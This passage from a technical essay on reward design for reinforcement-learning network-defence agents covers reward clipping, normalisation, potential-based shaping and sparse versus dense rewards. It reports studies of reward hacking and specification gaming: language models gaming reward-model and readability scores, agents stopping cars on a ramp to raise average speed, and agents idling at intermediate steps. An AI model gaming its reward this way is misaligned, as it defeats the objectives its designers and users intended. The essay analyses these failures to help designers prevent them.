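The two methods also produced different behaviour. In Ms. Pac-Man, clipping made the reward for eating a ghost, worth at least 100 points, the same as for a pellet worth 25. The Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent went straight for the valuable mothership, while the clipped agent shot at anything that moved and scored more in the long run. van Hasselt and colleagues suggest that both agents were too short-sighted because the discount factor of 0.99 covers only the next dozen or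 so seconds of play.

Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping in 32 of the 57 games, and the median difference was only 0.4%. Clipping works reasonably well in Atari because an agent that scores often usually ends up with a high total. Counting events is a much worse guide in network defence, where one disruption can matter more than many restores.

### Changing the scale in CAGE Challenge 2

Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, tested several reward scales in the CAGE simulator. They retrained the competition's winning agent in a version of the simulator with two bugs fixed. They trained one set of agents on the original rewards, one on rewards divided by 10, and one on rewards multiplied by 10. They trained a fourth set on unevenly scaled rewards, in which −0.1 stayed the same but −1 became −10 and −10 became −100.

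The researchers ran each version 15 times against each of two attackers. B-line knows the layout of the network and heads almost directly for the operational server, while Meander explores each zone thoroughly before moving on. The table shows the average scores over 100 steps, all measured with the original reward. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Reward used in training | Against B-line | Against Meander |
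|---|---|---|
| Original | −16.0 | −17.0 |
| Divided by 10 | −15.9 | −43.7 |
| Multiplied by 10 | −16.1 | −17.2 |
| Scaled unevenly | −15.7 | −42.2 |

Against B-line, none of the differences was statistically significant, although the agents with larger rewards learned faster at first. Against Meander, dividing the reward by 10 made the result far worse. Dividing by a constant doesn't change how the reward ranks policies, so the problem must lie in the training.

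Bates and colleagues think that very small, infrequent rewards give the agent too weak a signal. Another possible cause is the small bonus their training method adds for varied actions. They kept the weight of this bonus fixed, so dividing the rewards by 10 made the bonus ten times as large relative to the rewards, unless the software rescaled them internally. They also kept the learning rate and other settings the same throughout, and better settings for the smaller rewards might have closed the gap.

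The unevenly scaled reward is harder to interpret because it changed the trade-offs as well as the scale. If the restore penalty rose from 1 to 10, as the published values suggest, one restore was penalised as heavily as 100 steps of intrusion on a user machine. That could explain the poor score against Meander, although agents trained on the evenly reduced reward did about as badly with the trade-offs unchanged.

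The paper calls the rewards divided by 10 "normalised" and compares them with the clipping in the Atari work. But dividing −10, −1 and −0.1 by 10 keeps their proportions, so the experiment provides no evidence about how clipping would affect a defence agent.

### Adding a constant

Adding the same number to every reward doesn't change which policy is best, as long as all episodes have the same length. In 2026, Bates and colleagues tested whether it changes how well an agent learns. They again used the Yawning Titan reward of one point for each step that ends with a clean network, this time with ten machines. They subtracted a constant c from the reward at every step and did 25 training runs for each value of c: −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5.

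The constant c had a large effect on the agents' performance at first. If a computer network stays compromised, the total discounted reward that the agent must learn to predict is −c / (1 − γ). For example, with γ = 0.92, this total is 0 when c = 0 and −18.75 when c = 1.5. An untrained neural network predicts values near zero, so a large constant produces large errors.

These errors also held back the policy, because the software clipped the gradients for the policy and the predictions together. When the combined gradient exceeded a limit, the software shrank both parts by the same proportion. Bates and colleagues measured the prediction part as 4.3 times as long as the policy part at c = 0, and 14.4 times as long at c = 1.5. If the limit equalled the length of the policy part alone, the policy part would keep about 23% of its length at c = 0 and about 7% at c = 1.5. Clipping can therefore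 stop an agent from learning its objective, even though it leaves the objective unchanged.

The researchers then gave the policy and the predictions separate networks and separate gradient limits, and tuned some other settings. When the defender could only scan or restore, the constant c made almost no difference. When the defender could also place decoys and the order of moves was random, the average number of compromised machines was between 2.0 and 2.7 for the four lower constants, but 5.0 at c = 1.5. The changes removed most of the problem, though the other tuning makes it hard to say how much the separate limits contributed.

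A simpler precaution is to subtract the running average of the rewards. *Reward Centering* (2024) found that, in tasks that continue without resets, this makes standard training methods robust to a constant added to every reward. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) also found that it improved performance on average in simulated robot tasks and Atari games.

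Shifting every reward by a constant can change the agent's best strategy if the agent can affect the length of the episode. Suppose an episode ends when the attacker takes the database server, and the defender earns 0.5 per step until then, so it earns more by holding out longer. If the software subtracts 1 from every reward, the defender loses 0.5 per step and does best by giving up the server at once.

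### Rescaling during training

Some software estimates the reward's scale during training. Gymnasium, a library for building simulators, can divide each reward by the running standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the agent's discounted rewards. Stable-Baselines3, a widely used training library, can do the same and then clip the result, by default to between −10 and 10. Neither subtracts the average, so this scaling doesn't itself create the episode-length problem.

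A rare disaster can easily exceed a limit of 10 standard deviations. Suppose that after 10,000 ordinary steps the standard deviation is 2, and a breach then brings a penalty of 1,000. The breach raises the standard deviation to about 10, so the rescaled penalty would be −98, which the software clips to −10. The agent learns from the breach as if its penalty were about 100. The larger standard deviation also shrinks every ordinary reward to about a fifth of its former size.

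A reward of −1 can therefore have a different effect at different times in training. Gymnasium's documentation warns that the scale depends on past experience and will be wrong early in training or soon after the policy changes. The original proportions between rewards usually matter more to a security team than a perfectly steady scale, so it would be safer to estimate a divisor from trial runs that include disasters, fix it before training and turn off clipping.

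### Normalising several terms

GRPO, the language-model training method mentioned earlier, instead generates a group of answers to the same question and rescales their rewards within the group. It adds up the rewards for each answer, subtracts the group's average total and divides by the group's standard deviation. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this hides the size of differences between totals. Two answers with total rewards of 0 and 1 get normalised scores of −0.71 and 0.71, and so do two answers with totals of 0 and 2.

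The effect on a defence agent would be similar if it trained on pairs of attempts at the same incident. One pair might differ only by a restore, which has a penalty of 1, and another only by a disruption, which has a penalty of 10. The better attempt gets a normalised score of 0.71 in both cases, so training preserves the ranking within each pair but gives the two differences equal weight, even though one penalty is ten times the other.

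Within each group, the term that varies most has the greatest influence. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that, for uncorrelated terms and very large groups, a term's correlation with the training signal equals its standard deviation divided by that of the total. For example, if the standard deviation is 10 for weighted asset value and 1 for the weighted critical-vulnerability penalty, the correlations are about 0.995 and 0.10. Dividing the total by a single number leaves this imbalance unchanged.

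Ichihara and colleagues saw the consequences in English-to-Japanese translation, where they rewarded language models for accuracy and readability, and the readability reward varied more than the accuracy reward. One model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese, producing simple English instead. In one example, this English got a readability score of 0.99. A language model acting as judge preferred the trained model's translations to the untrained version's only 35.6% of the time.

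Both papers solve this by normalising each term separately before adding them. With this change, the judge in the translation test preferred the trained model 68.8% of the time. Liu and colleagues also found improvements in tests of tool use, mathematics and programming. With their method, a small model used the correct format for tool calls 80.7% of the time, compared with 76.3% under GRPO.

However, separate normalisation cancels weights that the designer has already built into the terms. Take a group containing only the two repair plans from the weekly example, with wC = 0.5 and wK = 5:

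| Term | Fix the critical flaw | Fix six minor flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Asset value | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| Staff time | 0 | 0 |
| Open critical flaws | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Total | 0 | 0 |

The plans tie, and would for any positive wK, because multiplying a term by 5 also multiplies its standard deviation by 5, so normalisation cancels the weight. Liu and colleagues avoid this by applying their weights after normalisation, but that changes what the weights mean. In this group, the critical flaw would then come first whenever wK was greater than wA, whereas with the original reward wK had to be more than twice wA.

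Separate normalisation also gives rare events more weight. A breach lies about ten standard deviations from the average if it happens in one attempt in a hundred, but only one if it happens in half of them. As an agent gets better at preventing breaches, it would learn from each remaining one as though the penalty had grown. This change in weighting may sometimes be desirable, but nobody chose it deliberately.

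Changing a weight may have little effect, even when it is applied in the right place. Liu and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems correctly and to keep its answers short, which was the much easier goal. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on one test by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a cut to 0.25 made a clear difference. Rewarding short answers only when they were also correct worked better. With Liu and colleagues' method, this raised accuracy on the same test from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

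A patching agent's reward could similarly include asset value only in weeks that end with no critical flaw open. In the weekly example, fixing the minor flaws would then earn −3 − wK, which is less than the 7 for fixing the critical flaw, whatever the weight. But if a critical flaw had no patch yet, the agent would get no credit for any repair and would do best by doing nothing, so the condition should cover only flaws the agent can fix.

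### When a limit on the reward helps

Clipping can reduce reward hacking when the highest rewards are the least trustworthy. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on scores from a second model that predicts which answers people prefer. As training went on, the scores kept rising while the answers got worse. Capping the score at a fixed value reduced the problem.

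The type of limit made a very large difference. The table shows how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to its answers before this training, adjusted for length.

| Treatment of the score | Preferred |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running average | 0.0% |
| Rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Compared with a reference answer, then put through an S-shaped curve | 70.8% |

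The clipping in the second row probably failed because its limits moved with the average. The upper limit rose as the model found ways to raise its score. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) had more success clipping the scores for individual reasoning steps. Combined with a method that kept the total reward bounded, the clipping reduced nonsensical text and unnecessary steps.

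The S-shaped curve compresses high and low scores without making them equal. It suits a language model that gets one score per answer, because a better answer still gets a higher reward. A security agent adds up rewards over many steps, and the curve can change how the totals rank. For example, rewards of 7 and −1 over two weeks total 6, while rewards of 2 and 2 total 4. Applying the standard curve, 1 / (1 + e⁻ʳ), to each reward changes the totals to 1.27 and 1.76, which reverses the ranking.

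A fixed ceiling makes most sense for a reward term based on uncertain estimates, such as a predicted reduction in risk, because a single mistaken estimate might otherwise earn the agent an enormous reward. Capping the penalty for a confirmed breach or outage is a poor choice, because the largest penalties represent real harm.

### What to log

Clipping is easy to miss because the agent's score can keep rising while the software discards the most important differences in reward. The basic safeguard is to record at every step the original reward, each of its terms, and the number the agent learns from. Bates and colleagues (2023) did this for the total reward, and Stable-Baselines3 has a function that returns the original reward. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) similarly trains on clipped rewards in Atari games but reports the original scores.

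The log should also record how often clipping changes the reward for each kind of event, because an overall percentage can hide the clipping of rare events. Agents trained on the competition's reward had 0.03 disruptions per 100 steps, so clipping the reward for every disruption and nothing else would change only 0.03% of their rewards.

Some other records help to separate a changed objective from a training problem:

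- the divisor over time, if the software rescales during training
- the clipping limits and library versions (an older version of Gymnasium's predecessor calculated the running scale incorrectly)
- the size of the gradients for the policy and for the predictions, and how often the software clips them

The designer can catch many of these faults before training by running a few known outcomes through the complete software. For CAGE Challenge 2, these might be one restore, ten steps of intrusion on a user machine, and one disruption. Their original totals are −1, −1 and −10, without discounting or any other penalties. If the agent receives −1, −1 and −1, clipping has removed the disruption penalty's extra weight. If it receives −1, −10 and −1, the software is keeping only the sign of each reward.

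## Rewarding intermediate steps or only the outcome

A designer can reward the steps that lead to a good defence or only the good defence. A dense reward scores many states and actions at every step. For example, the CAGE Challenge 2 reward scores compromised machines, restores and disruptions. A sparse reward gives points only in a few important states, for example 1 point for each step that ends with a clean network.

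Agents usually learn faster from dense rewards, which are given for intermediate steps as well as the outcome. The defender in CAGE Challenge 2 has 145 possible actions at each step. If it earned a reward only after three particular actions in a row, an untrained agent acting at random would succeed about once in three million attempts. Rewarding each correct action lets it start learning much sooner. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a review of such added rewards, cites theoretical work showing that agents can learn much faster when an informative reward comes within a few decisions of an action.

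Rewarding intermediate steps can lead the agent to pursue those rewards for their own sake. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes an example from 1998, in which two researchers rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point.

Yawning Titan's standard reward includes a questionable term of this kind. According to Bates and colleagues' summary, the defender earns 0.5 for doing nothing and is penalised for compromised machines only when they make up more than 30% of the network. In a network of ten machines, an agent can therefore earn 0.5 per step by doing nothing while an attacker holds three, and it has to act only when the attacker is about to take a fourth.

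### When the means pays better than the end

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how small such a payment can be and still ruin the result. Their example has three states: a common one where the agent spends most of its time, an intermediate one that it has to pass through, and a goal that is worth a lot. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to the common state. The following security version uses invented numbers:

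- In quiet periods the agent earns nothing. At each step there is a 1% chance that a suspicious machine appears.
- Scanning the suspicious machine costs 1 point per step. After each scan, the agent can scan again or evict the intruder.
- Evicting the intruder earns 100 points, and then the quiet period starts again.

An agent that scans once and then evicts the intruder takes 102 steps per case on average and earns 99 points, or 0.97 per step. Suppose the designer wants to encourage investigation and adds 1 point per scan instead of subtracting 1. The same agent now earns 101 / 102 = 0.99 per step, but an agent that scans the same machine forever earns 1. The agent that maximises this reward therefore never evicts anyone. Under the original reward, it earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

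In general, if p is the chance of a new case at each step and M is the reward for an eviction, endless scanning wins when the payment per scan is greater than

pM / (1 + p).

When intrusions are rarer, it takes a smaller reward per scan to distort the agent's behavior. If an intrusion occurs once in 10,000 steps, 0.01 points per scan is enough, even though an eviction still earns 100 points.

Marklund and colleagues prove a broader result for their example. Suppose the designer's reward for each state mixes in a fixed share of that state's long-run value, meaning the later rewards it leads to. However small the share, the best policy under this reward stays at the intermediate step forever if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit. They expect the same problem in other settings where the agent can rarely reach the goal but can easily repeat a step on the way to it.

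Network defence seems to fit that description, because real intrusions are rare and scans are always available. However, the proof covers only the three-state example, and a real intruder wouldn't wait on one machine while the agent scanned it. If the intruder spread, the penalties could outweigh the rewards for scanning. The problem also depends on scans earning a reward only while there is something to find, a rule that a designer might easily choose to discourage pointless scanning. If the agent earned the same reward for scanning healthy machines, it would lose almost nothing by evicting the intruder.

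Marklund and colleagues describe a similar failure in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Other researchers had trained an agent with a reward, learned from human feedback, for getting closer to a key. Reaching the key would have ended the level and stopped the rewards. The agent climbed to the top rung of a ladder on the way to the key and stayed there.

### Extra rewards that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to reward progress without changing which policy is best. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

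F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

They proved that adding F to any reward leaves the set of best policies unchanged. They also proved that no other kind of bonus for moving between states does this in every environment, apart from rescaling the reward or adding a constant.

The reason is that each potential appears twice, once when the agent enters a state and once when it leaves, and the two cancel. Over T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

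γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

As T grows, the first term shrinks to zero. The second depends only on the starting state, so it is the same for every policy.

For example, suppose a defender can keep a user machine clean with a decoy, or let the attacker in and restore the machine one step later. The CAGE penalties are 0.1 for each step the machine is compromised and 1 for each restore. To encourage restores, the designer considers either adding a bonus of 3 points for each one or giving the clean state a potential of 3 and the compromised state a potential of 0. The table shows totals over two steps with γ = 0.9.

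| Reward | Keep the machine clean | Let the attacker in, then restore |
|---|---|---|
| Original penalties | 0 | −0.1 − 0.9 = −1.0 |
| With 3 points per restore | 0 | −1.0 + 2.7 = 1.7 |
| With the potential | −0.57 | −1.0 − 0.57 = −1.57 |

With the simple bonus, the agent gains by letting the attacker in. With the potential, it loses 3 points when the attacker enters and gets 2.7 back for the restore, which is worth 2.43 after discounting, so it loses 0.57 overall. If it keeps the machine clean, it loses 0.3 per step, which also comes to 0.57 over the same two steps after discounting. The difference between the two choices is therefore 1.0, the same as without the extra reward.

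The same method would solve the scanning problem. If the scanning state had a potential of 1 and there were no discounting, the agent would gain 1 point when it started investigating, gain nothing for further scans, and lose the point when it evicted the intruder.

This method, called potential-based shaping, also preserves mistakes in the original reward. If the weights make six minor flaws worth more than a critical one, shaping keeps that preference. It can only help the agent find the best policy under the existing reward.

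Shaping may not even speed up learning. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the speed of learning depends on how the designer chooses the potential. Klassen's slides suggest using an estimate of each state's value under the best policy, but a designer who could estimate that accurately would have little need to train an agent. Bahrpeyma also cites experiments in which adding a constant to every potential changed how well shaping worked, although in theory it should have no effect.

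Ordinary training software can break the cancellation by stopping an episode after a fixed number of steps. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that the total then still includes the potential of the final state. In the example, restoring a compromised machine on the last step would earn an extra 2.7 and cost 1, so the agent would rebuild the machine for no benefit. The usual fix is to set the potential to zero at the end of every episode.

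Reward clipping causes the other problem. If the software limits the total reward at each step to between −1 and 1, the agent receives −1 instead of −3.1 for letting the attacker in, and 1 instead of 1.7 for the restore. The discounted total over the two steps is −1 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.1. Keeping the machine clean scores −0.57, so the agent again scores higher by letting the attacker in.

### Potentials for a network the defender can't fully see

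Most of the theory assumes that the potential depends on the full state of the environment, but a network defender sees only part of it. *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (2025) explains that in the CAGE simulator, the defender's observations depend on which machine it acted on and what it did there. Decoys can also produce alerts.

During training, the simulator tracks which machines the attacker controls, so it could calculate the potential from the true state. The extra rewards would still cancel out. But a hidden break-in would lower the agent's reward by 3 points without changing its observations, so the penalty would look like random noise to the agent and could slow learning.

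The designer could instead calculate the potential from what the defender has detected. Finding a compromised machine would then lower the potential, so the agent would lose points when a scan finds a compromise and regain them only after restoring the machine. These losses and gains still cancel in the long run, but early in training the agent might learn to avoid scanning before it learns about the later gain.

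A compromise is to average the potential over the possible states, weighted by their probabilities. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) does this for agents that can't observe with certainty how far a task has progressed. For example, suppose a clean machine has a potential of 3 and a compromised one has 0. If the defender estimates a 50% chance that a machine is clean, its potential is 1.5. If a scan raises the chance to 90%, the potential rises to 2.7. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent earns 0.9 × 2.7 − 1.5 = 0.93.

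The probabilities are hard to estimate well. If each of the 13 machines in the CAGE network can be clean, partly compromised or fully controlled, the network has about 1.6 million possible states, and their probabilities depend on an attacker whose plans the defender doesn't know. Bates and colleagues consider it an open question whether potential-based shaping can work in network defence.

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes a method that doesn't need a potential function and instead gradually reduces the weight of the extra rewards to zero during training. Training then ends on the original reward alone, which removes the wrong incentive. However, an agent that has spent most of its training learning to scan may no longer explore enough to find a better strategy.

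### Five rewards compared

Bates and colleagues tested whether a defence agent needs intermediate rewards. They compared five rewards in Yawning Titan and four of them in a corrected version of the CAGE simulator.

| Reward | Yawning Titan | CAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Clean network | +1 if no machine is compromised | +1 if no machine is compromised and the attacker is still in the user zone |
| Total loss | −1 if every machine is compromised | −1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server |
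| Combined sparse | Both of the above | Both of the above |
| Simple dense | −1 per compromised machine | Not tested |
| Complex dense | −1 per compromised machine, plus penalties for actions (0.5 for a restore, 0.25 for a decoy) | The competition's reward |

In Yawning Titan, the researchers used chains of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 machines. Either the attacker moved first in every step, the defender did, or they took turns going first, starting with one chosen at random. Taking turns sometimes let the attacker move twice in a row. For each combination of reward, network size and order, they trained 25 agents from scratch and tested each one in 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

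Each group of agents had learned from a different reward formula, so comparing their rewards would have been meaningless. Bates and colleagues instead counted the compromised machines in the middle of each step and at its end, and took the higher number. If the attacker held three machines halfway through a step and the defender then restored one, the score for that step was 3. They averaged these scores over all steps, and a lower average is better.

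They also reported the average score in the worst 5% of test episodes. For 1,000 episodes, this is the average of the worst 50. Risk managers in finance use the same measure, called conditional value at risk, because an ordinary average can hide rare but severe losses.

The table shows the Yawning Titan results for agents that could scan, restore machines and place decoys. The first two columns of numbers are averages over all network sizes and orders.

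| Reward | Compromised machines | Worst 5% of episodes | Compromised machines in networks of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined sparse | 2.00 | 2.16 | 6.58 |
| Clean network | 2.69 | 2.87 | 9.75 |
| Complex dense | 6.21 | 6.52 | 16.06 |
| Simple dense | 6.29 | 6.60 | 17.78 |
| Total loss | 10.29 | 10.90 | 26.76 |

The two best sparse rewards did much better than the two dense ones, mostly because of the results on larger networks. With two machines, all four scored between 0.60 and 0.98. Training with DQN instead gave a similar overall result, with averages of 1.12 and 1.48 for the best sparse rewards and 3.80 and 5.44 for the dense ones.

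Even the best agents did poorly when the order of moves was random. In networks of 50 machines, the attacker then held an average of 18 machines against agents trained with the combined sparse reward, 27 with the clean-network reward and 31 with the complex dense reward.

### Bad rewards or bad learning

Bates and colleagues argue that dense rewards can bias agents towards worse strategies, but this doesn't seem to be why the dense rewards failed in Yawning Titan. The simple dense reward there penalises almost exactly what the independent score counts, so the two should rank policies similarly.

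When the attacker moved first, an agent that restored a machine at every step would have ended every step with a clean network. This policy would have earned 0 under the simple dense reward, the best possible total, while the trained agents averaged −493. Under the complex dense reward, it would have earned −50, while the trained agents averaged −658. The agents failed to learn this better defence even though it would have earned more under both rewards.

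The size of the penalties may be part of the explanation. In a network of 50 machines, the simple dense reward can fall to −50 in a single step, while the sparse rewards stay between −1 and 1. The researchers used the training software's default settings for every reward, and other settings might have improved the results for the dense rewards. They ruled out the use of penalties instead of positive rewards as the main cause. In networks of ten machines where the attacker moved first, a reward of 1 point per clean machine gave a score of 1.64, close to the 1.82 for the equivalent penalties and much worse than the 0.90 for the sparse rewards.

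The total-loss reward failed in the opposite way. When the attacker moved first, agents trained on this reward earned an average of 0.0, the best possible total, while the attacker held an average of 9.3 machines in networks that averaged 17.4. The agents had learned to maximize the reward, but it is badly misspecified because it gives a network with one clean machine left the same score as a network with no intruder. Bates and colleagues also point out that the penalty becomes rarer as the agent improves, so the agent has less and less to learn from.

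The successful sparse rewards are also flawed, because they include no penalty for the defender's actions. When the attacker moved first in Yawning Titan, agents trained on the two best sparse rewards restored a machine in all 100 steps of every episode. That is a perfect defence by the independent score, but few organisations would accept a defence that constantly rebuilds machines. In CAGE, agents trained on the clean-network reward restored machines less often than those trained on the competition's reward (66 times per episode against 86), but still in about two of every three steps.

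### Fewer break-ins or fewer disruptions

The results were much closer on the CAGE network. The figures below are averages for agents trained with the same method as in the main Yawning Titan tests.

| Measure | Clean network | Combined sparse | Competition's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised machines | 1.29 | 1.35 | 1.41 |
| Compromised machines, worst 5% of episodes | 3.11 | 2.93 | 2.02 |
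| Times per episode the attacker took full control of an enterprise machine | 1.31 | 2.72 | 21.80 |
| Times per episode it took full control of the operational server | 0.33 | 3.94 | 8.12 |
| Disruptions of the operational server per episode | 0.28 | 2.56 | 0.03 |

Training on the clean-network reward left the fewest machines compromised on average, but only slightly fewer than training on the competition's reward. The 95% confidence intervals overlap (1.24 to 1.34 against 1.31 to 1.51), so the difference could be due to chance.

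The difference in full takeovers of enterprise machines and the operational server is far larger, but it probably overstates the advantage because the count doesn't measure how long the attacker stayed. A server that is never restored can be counted only once, even if the attacker keeps control of it, because further takeovers are possible only after a restore. Agents trained on the competition's reward kept restoring enterprise machines, so many of the 21.80 takeovers must have been repeat takeovers of restored machines.

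However, agents trained on the clean-network reward suffered about nine times as many disruptions and did worse in the bad episodes. Bates and colleagues also scored these agents on the competition's reward. The agents did slightly better at the median than agents trained on that reward (−0.97 per step compared with −1.09) but worse on average (−1.37 versus −0.99), which suggests that they usually did well and occasionally failed badly.

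The researchers attribute the poor average to disruptions. But at 10 points each, 0.28 disruptions per episode would lower the average by only 0.028 per step, far less than the 0.40 gap between the median and the average. If the counts describe the same agents, long periods when the attacker controlled a server would be a better explanation.

Over an episode of 100 steps, training on the clean-network reward instead of the competition's reduces compromise by 0.12 × 100 = 12 machine-steps, where one machine-step is one machine compromised for one step, but adds 0.25 disruptions. The two policies are equally good if one disruption is as bad as 12 / 0.25 = 48 machine-steps. A factory that stops when its operational server goes down would probably prefer the agent trained on the competition's reward, while a company that keeps customer records on its enterprise servers might well prefer the other.

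Bates and colleagues suggest that agents trained on the competition's reward may have learned to sacrifice the enterprise zone, keeping the attacker busy there so that it never reaches the operational server. They consider this untenable in a real network. They also think more tuning might reduce the disruptions that occur with the sparse rewards.

Results for the combined sparse reward give some support to that idea. It penalises disruptions, which the clean-network reward doesn't, yet its agents had 2.56 disruptions per episode, compared with 0.28 under the clean-network reward. Adding a penalty for disruptions can't make the best policy more prone to them, so the likely cause is poor training. These tests used only the direct B-line attacker, and an attacker that explores the network first could change the comparison.

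### When an agent can learn from a sparse reward

An agent can learn from a sparse reward only if it sometimes earns it. The defenders in these experiments start with an almost clean network, so even an untrained agent can earn a few points before the attacker spreads. Bates and colleagues warn that this may not hold in other fields where safety matters, and they don't claim that sparse rewards are always better. An agent that starts defending a badly compromised network might never get it clean, and would then learn nothing from the clean-network reward.

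The clean-network reward had already failed in this way in an earlier version of the study, *Less is more?* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025), which tested agents that moved before the attacker and had no decoys. The attacker again struck in nine steps out of ten, so even a perfect defender could end only about one step in ten with a clean network. The table shows the average number of compromised machines.

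| Machines in the network | Clean-network reward | Simple dense reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.06 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 3.91 | 1.76 |
| 20 | 6.98 | 2.88 |
| 50 | 12.68 | 8.30 |

Adding decoys allowed the defender to stop attacks in advance. Training with the clean-network reward then led to a perfect score of 0 in networks of up to 20 machines, and 1.36 in the network of 50. The reward formula was the same with and without decoys, so a designer needs to know what the agent can do to judge whether a sparse reward is suitable.

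The advice from the workshop of 25 specialists is similar. Hicks and colleagues recommend that designers explain how the reward follows from the defensive objective, avoid unnecessary intermediate rewards, and reward only a few goals that the agent can realistically reach. They also say designers have to balance sparsity against the difficulty of exploring, and suggest starting with small networks and moving to larger ones during training. This is useful professional advice but not independent confirmation, because Hicks and Bates led the workshop paper and also wrote the studies it cites on this point.

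Patching agents usually start far from any ideal state. If an agent earned 1 point for each week that ended with no critical flaw open, it would probably never earn a point in a large organisation, where new flaws keep appearing. A more realistic goal would be to have no critical flaw more than two weeks old on any important machine, if the available staff can achieve that.

Potential-based shaping may also be easier to use for patching than for fighting intruders, because the organisation has a list of its known flaws and doesn't have to guess where an attacker is. The potential could fall by 1 for each overdue flaw. Ignoring discounting, the agent would then gain a point for each overdue flaw it fixed and lose a point for each flaw that became overdue. The sparse goal would still determine which policy is best.

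## How far training will exploit a flaw in the reward

Nearly every practical reward ranks some policies wrongly, so the designer has to judge which flaws training is likely to exploit and how much damage that would do. Most of the evidence comes from work outside security, on simulated traffic, simulated patients and, more recently, language models that use tools.

### Nine faulty rewards

In 2022, Pan and colleagues wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulators: road traffic, an epidemic, insulin treatment for diabetes and the Atari game Riverraid. For each faulty reward, they wrote a "true" reward to represent the intended objective. They trained neural networks of different sizes on the faulty rewards. The largest networks had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. They then measured how the trained agents scored on the true reward.

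| Simulator | Flaw in the reward | Kind of flaw | Did the true reward fall? | Suddenly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Weights | No | – |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Measure | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Health cost weighted too low | Weights | No | – |
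| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Measure | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Penalty for jerky movement too small | Weights | No | – |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Measure | No | – |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost | Measure | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases as the networks grew. In four of those five, it dropped suddenly at a certain network size, usually because larger agents had switched to a different strategy.

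In the clearest example, agents were rewarded for the average speed of cars where a ramp joins a highway. Agents with small networks let their cars merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. If merging holds ten cars to 20 metres per second, the average is 20. If one car stops and the other nine drive at 25, the average is 22.5, although the stopped car never arrives. A patching agent rewarded for a short average repair time could do something similar by never starting the slow repairs.

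Only one of the four wrong weightings did harm, while three of the four wrong measures did, as did the single case of narrow scope. Nine cases are too few to show that wrong weights are fairly safe. If wrong weights and wrong measures were equally likely to do harm, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about a quarter of the time. Pan and colleagues also chose how wrong to make each weight, and a larger error might have done more harm.

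Some of the apparently harmless flaws did harm under other conditions. When Pan and colleagues trained a Riverraid agent for longer on the reward that penalised jerky movement too little, the true reward rose and then fell. Some agents trained with the shooting penalty found a simulator bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game ran on. In a separate test of ways to detect bad policies, one of the researchers labelled as "problematic" seven of ten policies trained with a wrong weighting on the merging road. The wrong weighting appears to be that of the acceleration penalty, which the main results list as harmless. If that case and the longer Riverraid training both count as failures, three of the four wrong weightings did harm, the same share as for wrong measures.

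Whether one of the five failures is really a failure also depends on whose objective is used. The larger insulin agents lowered patients' health risk but gave them more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because they took the view of a patient who wants the cheapest treatment, with insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350. *Correlated Proxies* uses a related simulator but treats health as the true objective and saving money as the flaw. A security team and a finance department could disagree in the same way about whether a patching agent had failed.

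Like larger networks, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward in the traffic simulator, while the written reward stayed about the same. In the epidemic simulation, more testing gave the agent better information, but the true reward fell slightly. A security team that gives its agent better sensors or more precise actions therefore needs to recheck known flaws in the reward.

A high correlation between the training reward and the true reward gave little protection. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over 30 simulated runs per agent and usually found it strongly positive, even where the true reward declined. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is likely because training pushes the agent into unusual situations, where a relationship that held in ordinary data can break down. A designer therefore can't dismiss a flaw just because reward and security rose together in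 past records.

### When no misranking is possible

Skalse and colleagues prove that nearly every written reward is hackable, but they assume the agent is free to act at random. They also prove that for any finite set of policies in which at least two behave differently, some written reward differs from the true one without reversing its ranking of any two policies.

Suppose a team wants an agent to patch three servers, each worth 1 point, but the reward counts only the first two. If the agent can't partly patch a server, a worse choice never earns a higher reward than a better one. Any two choices with different rewards differ by at least 1 point, and the omitted server can offset at most 1 point of that difference, so it can't reverse the ranking. If the reward counted only the first server, patching that one would earn a higher reward than patching the other two, even though it is worth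 1 point less to the team.

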